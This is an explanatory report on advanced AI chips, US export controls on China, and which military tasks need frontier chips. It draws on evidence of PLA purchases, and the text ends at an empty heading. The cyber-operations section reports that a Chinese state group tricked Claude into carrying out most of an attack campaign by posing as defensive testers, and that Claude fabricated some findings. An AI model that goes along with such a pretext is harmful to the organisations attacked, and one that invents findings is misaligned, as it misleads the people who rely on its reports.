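# Advanced AI chips, military power and the case for keeping China one generation behind

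## What is an advanced AI chip, and what counts as one generation?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies use thousands of them in data centres to build and run chatbots, image generators and software agents. Armed forces can use the same chips, which makes them dual-use goods. Since October 2022 the United States has required firms to get a government licence before selling the most capable ones to China. Some people argue that American firms should be allowed to sell China chips about one generation old, so that China stays behind while the firms keep the business. How far behind China would stay depends on what a generation is, and people use the word in at least three senses.

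### What the chip does

Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which drew computer-game images by doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in grids. To produce an output, the computer multiplies the input by one grid after another, and each step consists of a huge number of small multiplications that do not depend on each other. A GPU does many thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor has only a few dozen cores to do them.

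Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace the main design changes. In 2017 NVIDIA, the American firm that dominates the market, added "tensor cores", circuits that multiply small grids of numbers and add up the results. Each of the first tensor cores completed 64 multiply-and-add operations per tick of the chip's clock. AI chips also use shorter numbers, because AI models can run with 16 binary digits (bits) per number, and lately with 8 or 4, while scientific computing often needs 64. Halving the length usually doubles the speed but reduces precision.

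Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them. In training, the developer feeds text or images into a model, measures how far its predictions miss, adjusts its weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics industry, therefore ties the speed of this step to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

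A model with 40 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 80 gigabytes. To generate one token for a single user, the chip has to read all those weights once, which takes about 17 milliseconds on NVIDIA's H200 at its listed bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the tensor cores are idle nearly all the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that each reading of the weights is shared among them, but that takes more memory. NVIDIA's own comparison of the H200 with its predecessor, the H100, is consistent with this account. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory, and NVIDIA claims that it runs one well-known language model 1.9 times as fast. In that test the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only 8. The 1.9 figure deserves some caution because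 it comes from the manufacturer's own benchmark.

Memory bandwidth has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a single number for "performance" can't describe progress in both. Across NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth about every 3.3 or 3.4 years.

### Why thousands of chips work as one

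No single chip could train a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) within a human lifetime. A realistic training run for a large recent model takes 10^26 operations, which would occupy one H200 for about 3,200 years at its full 16-bit speed. NVIDIA's data sheet for its Blackwell chips uses a cluster of 32,768 chips as its training example (NVIDIA, 2026). That many H200s would finish the run in about 36 days at full speed, though real clusters are slower because chips spend part of the time waiting for data.

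Engineers divide training among chips by giving each one a share of the data, a part of the model, or both. The chips have to exchange results at every step, and a slow connection delays all of them. This is why NVIDIA sells networking equipment along with its processors and describes a large site as one distributed computing engine. Inference needs clusters too, since the largest models do not fit into one chip's memory. NVIDIA's newest system puts 72 chips into a cabinet, or rack, where they work as one computer. According to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), the company was shipping more than 1,000 such racks, or about 72,000 chips, a month by December 2026.

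What a country or company can do with AI thus depends on its total computing power, or compute, which is the number of its chips weighted by the performance of each.

### Who makes them

Very few firms can make these chips, and they depend on each other. NVIDIA and its smaller American rival AMD design chips but own no factories to make them. Del Sozzo and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPU sales above 90%. Chip speed alone no longer explains that lead. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 16 bits, but developers have written their programs for NVIDIA's software, and switching is difficult.

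Both firms rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China.

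An AI chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that Micron had effectively no chance of supplying HBM for NVIDIA's newest chip, which carries eight stacks. That would leave two suppliers. Assembly is much more spread out. NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on its newest systems, with 150 partner firms in Taiwan alone.

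### Licences, and how the law measures a chip

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission, called a licence, before selling an item abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls for dual-use goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to keep a list of controlled items and forbid unlicensed exports of them, as BIS recounts in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The law also covers resale from one foreign country to another.

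A seller applies for an export license with details of the product and the buyer, and BIS decides together with other agencies. BIS refuses by default under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review means it decides each application on its merits. The standard affects how many firms apply. When BIS moved some chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

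BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Chipmakers' data sheets already count both, so in practice the calculation is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

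Many published TPP figures are wrong because they use speeds that assume sparsity. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles the advertised speed. TPP uses the "dense" speed, which excludes this shortcut. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the dense figure is about 989, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Using the sparse figure by mistake gives nearly 32,000, which would put the H200 above the limit of 21,000 in the January 2026 rule instead of well below it.

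| Chip | Product line | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power | On the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | Hopper | about 2,400 | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W | 2024 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Ascend | about 12,000 | 3.2 TB/s | no confirmed figure | 2025 |
| NVIDIA H200 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W | 2024 |
| NVIDIA B200 | Blackwell | about 36,000 | 7.7 TB/s | 1,000 W | 2024 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Rubin | about 140,000 | 19.2 TB/s | 2,300 W (press report) | 2026 |

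The H20 is a chip that NVIDIA cut down to meet US rules for China. It performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply about the same TPP. They put NVIDIA's best chip of 2025, the B300, at 23.6 times the H20, and their figures give the B300 a TPP of about 56,000.

The B200 entry is for the version in eight-chip servers. NVIDIA also sells a faster Blackwell version in 72-chip racks, where each chip has a TPP of 40,000 and a power limit of 1,200 watts.

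The figures for the Ascend 910C, made by the Chinese firm Huawei, are the least certain in the table. Its TPP is calculated from the roughly 750 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second that Huawei engineers reported in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the H200 only marginally more powerful than the 910C. That seems generous to Huawei, since by these figures the H200 has about 30% more arithmetic speed and 50% more bandwidth.

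For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 17,500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits and 4,000 trillion at 16 bits. The TPP of 140,000 comes from the 8-bit figure (the 4-bit figure gives the same result); at 16 bits alone it would be 64,000. So part of the jump from Blackwell to Rubin is available only to users whose models work at lower precision. Vendor pages such as Hashrate Index give Rubin a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, a figure NVIDIA has marked as preliminary. NVIDIA's page for the rack it now sells lists 19.2 terabytes per second. That page gives no power figure, and the 2,300 watts come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

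TPP doesn't include memory, so it can be a poor guide to a chip's speed on some tasks. The H20, for example, has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth. For the single user in the earlier calculation, the H20 would take 20 milliseconds per token, compared with 17 for the H200. It would be much slower than the H200 in training or when serving many users at once.

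### Three meanings of "generation"

To chipmakers, a generation is a new manufacturing process that prints smaller features, so more transistors fit in the same area. TSMC labels its processes in nanometres (7, 5, 3), but these are now trade names and don't match the size of any real part. Buyers usually mean a product line, such as NVIDIA's Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) or Rubin (2026). In policy debates, the word often means a lag, measured as the number of months since the leading country's best chips passed a given level of performance.

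The choice of meaning matters because new product lines do not always arrive on a regular schedule with a new manufacturing step. Sun (2025), in an online comparison of NVIDIA's chips, lists the H100 under TSMC's 4N process and the Blackwell chips under 4NP, and both are versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre technology. A buyer moving from the H200, a Hopper chip, to the B200, a Blackwell chip, therefore gains a product line without a full manufacturing step. Most of the extra performance comes from packaging. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the machines can print, joined so that they act as one chip. Each piece has a TPP of about 18,000, against 15,800 for the single piece in an H200.

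Product line and manufacturing process can also understate the gap between two chips. The H20 matches the H200 on both, yet Del Sozzo and colleagues find that rules with the H20 as the best permitted chip limit buyers to a level of performance that NVIDIA surpassed in 2020. The H20 reached the market about four years after that.

Huawei's 910C isn't part of NVIDIA's sequence of product lines, so its generation can be judged only by manufacturing process or by date. Its silicon comes from a 7-nanometre-class process, one step behind the H200's and two behind the 3-nanometre process TSMC uses to make Rubin. Huawei makes up for much of this gap by joining two pieces of silicon in one package. Even so, NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, has a higher total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, which shipped in quantity about three years later.

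A chip also falls further behind as newer ones ship. The H200 was one product line behind Blackwell in December 2025, when the US government agreed to let it go to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported the first Rubin shipments in August 2026, which put the H200 two lines behind. At the end of 2026, the H200's lag is about two years if counted from 2024, when Blackwell overtook it, or four if counted from 2022, when the H100 already offered the same arithmetic speed. The H200's launch date is also ambiguous, because the preliminary data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) dates from November 2023 but customers got the chip only in 2024.

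The January 2026 BIS rule sets fixed limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, and the H200 is one example of a chip that falls under them. The rule therefore doesn't set a constant lag in any of the three senses. Each time NVIDIA releases a faster chip, the best chip that China may apply to buy falls further behind, unless BIS raises the limits.

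## Which military tasks depend on advanced chips, and which do not?

The US limits on chip performance and bandwidth rest on the claim that chips above the limits would strengthen China's military. BIS made this claim when it introduced the controls in October 2022 and gave a somewhat different version a year later.

### The official case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. BIS also lists autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software learns to recognise unfamiliar enemy signals and choose a response. The most serious use it lists is designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which fly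 at more than five times the speed of sound. BIS also cites the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a human-rights reason for the controls.

The controls also cover civilian buyers. BIS cites "military-civil fusion" as the reason, meaning China's policy of removing the barriers between the defence industry and civilian research and commerce. Under that policy, a seller can't easily tell whether a chip will end up in a weapons programme.

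A year later, frontier models had moved to the centre of the argument. The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covers more chips because BIS had learned that some uncontrolled ones were nearly as good for training AI models. BIS lists eight uses in war for which it thinks frontier models have the most potential:

- unmanned combat systems
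- awareness of the battlefield and decision making
- "multidomain" operations, which combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace
- automatic target recognition
- autopiloting
- "missile fusion" (probably the combining of data from several sensors)
- precise guidance for hypersonic vehicles
- cyber attacks

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made a broader argument in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on 24 October 2024. He called the restricted chips "necessary to train and use frontier AI systems with national security implications", so his concern included running the models as well as building them. He said AI was already changing logistics, the search for cyber vulnerabilities and intelligence analysis, and would later change how armed forces train and fight. He also acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether AI would keep accelerating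 or level off. The controls are therefore partly insurance against an outcome the US government could not predict.

Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor Sullivan explained how much worse China would perform each task on older chips. In the background section of its January 2026 rule, BIS refers to America's technological superiority and its leadership in AI but lists no military tasks. Judging the claim requires looking at the computation each task involves and where the computer is located.

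### Chips inside weapons

Many times a second, a guided missile's computer reads the motion sensors and any available satellite navigation signals, estimates the missile's position, compares it with the planned path and moves the fins. This takes very little arithmetic by modern standards. The computer must also run on little power, survive shock and heat, and work after what may be years in storage. Engineers therefore tend to prefer chips they have tested for a long time to the newest ones.

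The F-22, for many years the most capable American fighter aircraft, shows how old such chips can be. *Export Controls* (2002), an audit for the US Congress by what was then the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the aircraft was in preproduction testing in April 2002 after a decade of development. Its avionics, the electronics for flying and fighting, relied on an Intel i960MX processor with features of 0.8 micron (800 nanometres), while the best Chinese plants could print features of 0.18 micron. GAO treats every reduction in feature size as a new generation, and by that count the F-22's processor was at least four generations behind what China could make.

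So China couldn't make an F-22, even though it could make more advanced chips than the one in the plane. Its first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017. Defence experts told GAO that Chinese firms had trouble turning theory and design into reliable weapons and lacked basic skills, such as making complex systems work together. They also described the industry as compartmentalised and averse to risk. Better chips would not have solved any of these problems.

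The F-22 example covers only one processor at one date, and that processor did not have to run an AI model. A senior Defense Department official also told GAO that better Chinese chips would have direct uses in future systems such as advanced phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish. In 2022 BIS made a similar point about satellites, because the newest type of transistor withstands radiation well. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are about how modern a chip's manufacturing process is. They don't show that a weapon needs anything like an H200, which draws 700 watts and is built for a data centre.

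Like the F-22, Russian weapons used in Ukraine suggest that modern weapons can work without the most advanced chips. Byrne, Somerville and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles and drones, for *Silicon Lifeline* (2022). They found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, many of them ordinary commercial parts such as memory chips and signal processors.

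Some drones now carry a small AI computer as well. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can look for targets on its own. Because the computer is on board, the drone can keep working when jamming cuts the link to its operator. This task needs a fairly modern chip, but a small one. NVIDIA lists the fastest Orin module at 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which gives a TPP of only about 1,100.

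The lowest TPP threshold in the 2023 rule is 1,600. BIS also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, because it was targeting chips that can train large AI systems. The limits on data-centre chips do not cover such modules, though separate sanctions forbid selling them to Russia.

### Simulating nuclear explosions and hypersonic flight

Weapons designers use supercomputers to predict what they can't easily test. A simulation program divides the weapon and the space around it into millions or billions of small cells. It then calculates, in tiny time steps, how the pressure, temperature and material in each cell affect neighboring cells. For a hypersonic missile, the simulation predicts how hot its skin gets and what forces act on it. For a nuclear weapon, the program has to track how metal behaves under extreme compression and how neutrons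 and radiation move through it.

Smaller cells give a more accurate result but take much more computation. Halving their width in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the computation grows about 16-fold. A weapons laboratory can therefore always use a faster machine, though each further gain in detail takes more computation than the last.

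Designers in the 1950s built thermonuclear weapons with computers far slower than a modern phone, but they could test their designs by exploding them. China announced a halt to its nuclear tests in 1996, so it has to rely partly on simulation instead. BIS cites the heavy computation needed to model nuclear explosions and missiles as a reason for its controls. It had already restricted sales to four Chinese organisations in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear explosive work. This is evidence of what US officials believed, but not of what the Chinese laboratories gained from the machines.

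Newer AI chips are not necessarily better for simulations, which usually need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over many steps. NVIDIA has been reducing 64-bit speed to make room for the shorter numbers that AI models use. According to its data sheets, the H200 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the newer B200 about 37 trillion and the B300 little more than 1 trillion. Programmers can recover some of the lost speed by combining many shorter operations into a 64-bit result, but a laboratory that runs its existing programs unchanged could well be better off buying the older chip. TPP doesn't show this because it counts only the highest result across all bit lengths.

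China can also build large scientific computers without American accelerators. Its Sunway TaihuLight, which uses processors designed in China, became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016. China does not need the newest AI chips to simulate a warhead, though export controls may still make its supercomputers more expensive or less efficient.

### Images, signals and decisions

A commander's staff has to find targets in large volumes of images, signals and reports, then decide what to do about them. The best-documented AI system for this is the US military's Maven Smart System, which began in 2017 as an effort to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir built the present system.

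According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another program proposes a weapon for each target. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

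US forces used Maven during the 2021 Kabul airlift and, in 2022, to supply target coordinates to Ukraine. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly helped them process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The head of the US agency that then oversaw Maven said it could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One Army corps is also said to have used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

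These figures call for caution because they come from officials and the company's supporters, and they count the targets the system produced without showing how many were correct or worth hitting. Newsmax reports that United Nations experts have warned that such models pick up biases from their training data.

The armed forces clearly find Maven useful. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a plan to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that same month that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

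Finding objects in images takes relatively little computing. A large object detector of the widely used YOLO family needs about 0.25 trillion operations for a picture of 640 by 640 pixels. A satellite image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels contains about 2,200 such pictures. NVIDIA's H20, the cut-down chip for China, would process them in about four seconds at full speed, or 11 seconds at a more realistic third of that speed. If each pixel covers half a metre of ground, 100 H20s could search an area as large as all the land on Earth in less than a day. The supply of fresh satellite images would therefore limit an armed force's searches long before the supply of chips did.

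A jammer has to analyse and respond to an enemy radar signal within a fraction of a second, so its processor must be on the aircraft or ship and faces the same limits as other chips in weapons. Analysts can examine recorded radio and radar signals later in a data centre, using models that may be larger.

Language models can summarise intelligence reports, compare them and answer questions about them, but they need far more computing power than object detectors. The Pentagon's Maven system uses Claude, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, although the Pentagon has fallen out with Anthropic over safety guardrails and declared the company a supply-chain risk.

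A single copy of a very large model doesn't need many chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so ten could hold the weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some memory for running the model. A headquarters could run this model on chips from 2024. Serving 100,000 people at once would take many more chips, and newer ones would use less electricity. The age of the chips therefore affects the cost and the number of users much more than whether the task is possible.

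Some of this work also has to happen close to the front, where a headquarters can't count on a link to a distant data centre. The US Army's TITAN, a truck-mounted ground station that collects sensor data and helps find targets, is now going into production. The Army expects eight of them within 18 months (Lawrence 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). The truck's space and power limit what the station can run, however good the chips in data centres at home are.

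Commanders also need more than chips. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, find that interest in AI is strongest at the operational level of war, where staffs must quickly combine a lot of information to make life-and-death decisions. They caution that enthusiasm for such systems should be matched by an understanding of their limits. In the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) go further and call the race to deploy AI "the wrong race", because armed forces should compete on the quality of their analysis. A force with older chips could do better in that competition if it had better data and better-trained staff.

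### Cyber operations

In a cyber operation, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and act over many steps) looks for weaknesses in a computer network and tries to exploit them. The model runs in a data centre and may generate a lot of text for each attempt, so more chips allow more attempts at once. Model quality matters more here than in most military tasks, because defenders also use AI and can fix any flaw they find first.

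In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first known large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. It attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tricked Claude by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also fabricated some findings, so the human operators had to check its work.

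The group did all this through an American company's commercial service and needed no advanced chips of its own, so chip controls could not have stopped it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried a more direct measure, requiring Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public AI models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it within 18 months. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model had yet finished the attack, and the models' activity was fairly easy to detect.

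By July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had seen models finish such a test. They compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
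| Most severe type of break-in achieved, out of 41 known browser flaws | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from the models than these results suggest. Still, the gap is large on all three measures. The test can't establish whether the chip controls caused it, because it doesn't separate the effect of computing power from differences in data, methods or staff. Kimi K3 also finished the attack once, so a Chinese developer had reached this level despite almost four years of controls.

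In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version of that framework, this level is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The classification is OpenAI's own judgement, and the publicly released version of the model refuses advanced cyber requests.

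It is still uncertain how much damage such models could do in a war. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI does not yet let attackers into systems with sound basic security. The campaigns they review exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Their paper appeared in August 2026, before OpenAI's designation of Astra, so this conclusion may already be too cautious.

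### Training the models

Training a frontier model takes far more chips than any of the tasks above. The image-recognition models in a system like Maven are tiny by comparison. Suppose that developers train the detector described above on five million labelled pictures and go through the whole set 100 times. Training costs about three times as much per picture as use, or 0.75 trillion operations, so the total is

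5,000,000 × 100 × 0.75 trillion ≈ 4 × 10^20 operations.

A single H200 at full speed could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^20 operations in less than five days. A frontier run of 10^26 operations is about 250,000 times as large. For target recognition, labelled pictures of the right launchers and ships are probably harder to get than the chips.

Training the large models takes a great deal of computing power but doesn't require one particular chip. BIS acknowledged this in 2023, when it extended the controls to less powerful chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. Measured by TPP, about nine H200s match one Rubin chip. They draw some 6,300 watts against Rubin's reported 2,300, and a larger cluster loses more time to communication between chips and to breakdowns. If the developer trains at 16 bits, however, four H200s are enough,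 and they draw only 2,800 watts. Older chips therefore put a country at a disadvantage, but how much depends on the training method and on how many chips the country can get.

An armed force doesn't have to train such a model itself. The Pentagon and the Chinese hackers got Claude from the same private company. A Chinese military unit could use a model that a civilian Chinese firm had trained, even if the unit never bought a chip. This is the best argument for controls that cover civilian buyers, and it is stronger for frontier models than for missile guidance, where civilian data centres contribute little.

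The Pentagon has requested nearly $30 billion for AI supercomputing in fiscal year 2027, according to DefenseScoop, so the US government evidently expects its forces to need much more computing power. The request doesn't show what the computers will achieve.

### Where the newest chips matter

Five of the eight uses on BIS's 2023 list run mainly on computers inside a vehicle or weapon: unmanned combat systems, target recognition, autopiloting, missile fusion and hypersonic guidance. Restricting data-centre chips affects these only indirectly, through design and training, and most of the models are small enough to train on a few older chips. That could change if drones begin to carry much larger models.

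Decision making, multidomain operations and cyber attacks can all use frontier models in data centres, so the newest chips matter more for these tasks. They matter most in cyber operations, because a slightly better model may find a flaw that the defender's model missed. They matter less for staff work, because last year's model can still summarise a report and can run on older chips. Nuclear and hypersonic simulation needs large computers, but the newest AI chips can be worse at it.

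The military case for keeping the newest chips from China is therefore mainly about frontier models. Its strength depends on how much those models add to military power and whether China can make up for having older chips by using more of them.

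## What is known about the Chinese military's use of American chips?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have sought American AI chips since at least 2019, including after the United States restricted their sale. The public evidence doesn't establish how many they got. Most of it consists of procurement notices, in which a military unit requests goods or names the winning bidder. These notices show what a unit wanted or what a supplier agreed to provide, but not whether the chips were delivered.

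### Procurement records

For *Silicon Twist* (2022), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. CSET found 24 contracts for AI chips. It could identify 97 individual chips, and American companies had designed nearly all of them. It found no order for a high-end AI chip designed by Huawei or any other Chinese company.

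The true number was probably higher, because only 11 of the 24 contracts stated a quantity. Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* adds that the PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts in the same period, which the researchers could not examine. The purchases they found were probably legal. CSET thinks it likely that none of the 97 chips needed an export licence at the time, and none of the seven suppliers was on a US control list. CSET concluded that controls aimed at particular buyers would not be enough and proposed limits on a chip's technical features instead, though it advised against a complete embargo. BIS introduced technical limits in October 2022.

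In June 2026, WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, published a larger study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*. It covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific chip. NVIDIA's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records. The A800, which NVIDIA designed to comply with the 2022 rules, appears in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and the Cyberspace Force. One cyber unit wanted its A100 servers to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

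WireScreen's figures can't be compared with CSET's count of 97 chips, because WireScreen counted records. They also don't show how much of the PLA's computing power comes from American chips, since the study is about export-controlled chips.

John Costello, who wrote the study, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. His claim goes further than the data allow, because the records don't document final delivery, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* both note. Still, it is hard to believe that all the orders failed, since the PLA kept placing them for years and Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner.

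The controls did make buying harder. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, could not complete some of its tenders for American chips after the 2022 and 2023 rules and had to reissue them in another form. Costello estimates that the military needed about a year to adapt. The military turned to new suppliers, including one-person firms and a food trader that suddenly became a chip distributor. Some units asked for NVIDIA chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchase would look domestic.

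Universities provide more recent evidence. Northwestern Polytechnical University researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, since 2001. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports that the university bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* found a notice for two more for its cybersecurity school. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

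A tie to the defence industry doesn't establish a military use. The two H200s that Reuters found were for the university's management school.

### Papers from a nuclear-weapons laboratory

Research papers are better evidence of use than tenders, because scientists name the hardware they worked with. The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), China's main nuclear-weapons institute, has been on the US blacklist since 1997. *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found at least 34 CAEP papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts judged at least seven relevant to maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six of the seven concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off small fusion reactions. Countries that no longer test their weapons use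 such experiments to refine their simulation programs.

CAEP had also bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, through Chinese resellers. One tender from November 2020 was for 60 Intel processors and 49 NVIDIA chips. Only four of the NVIDIA chips were V100s, the company's first data-centre chip with tensor cores. Other purchases included parts that anyone could order on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. One of the fusion papers mentions a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for computer games. NVIDIA replied that no company can control where every PC ends up, which is a fair answer for parts sold this widely.

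A blacklist more than 20 years old did not keep American chips out of a weapons laboratory. But the laboratory did useful work with ordinary chips, so its purchases are weak evidence for restricting the newest AI chips.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

The PLA also wants Chinese AI models, some of which were trained on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick describe several tenders for systems that use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system that could translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another tender was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks.

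US officials have also accused the companies themselves. In June 2025 an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that NVIDIA had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). He acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when NVIDIA gave the help. The tenders support his claim that the military wants DeepSeek's models, but they don't show that DeepSeek works with the military, because the company publishes its models' weights for anyone to download.

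The case against Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, has the same gap. One PLA laboratory wanted to use a Qwen model, but it could have downloaded that too. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and the search company Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reports that the Pentagon cited their affiliation with China's industry ministry. The Pentagon argued that their commercial work supports the defence industry even without direct ties to the military.

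Being on the list is therefore not evidence of a military contract. The listing bars the Pentagon from doing business with the company but is not a formal sanction. Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* reports that both companies rejected the designation. Alibaba said it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy, and threatened legal action.

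### Why a civilian sale is hard to keep civilian

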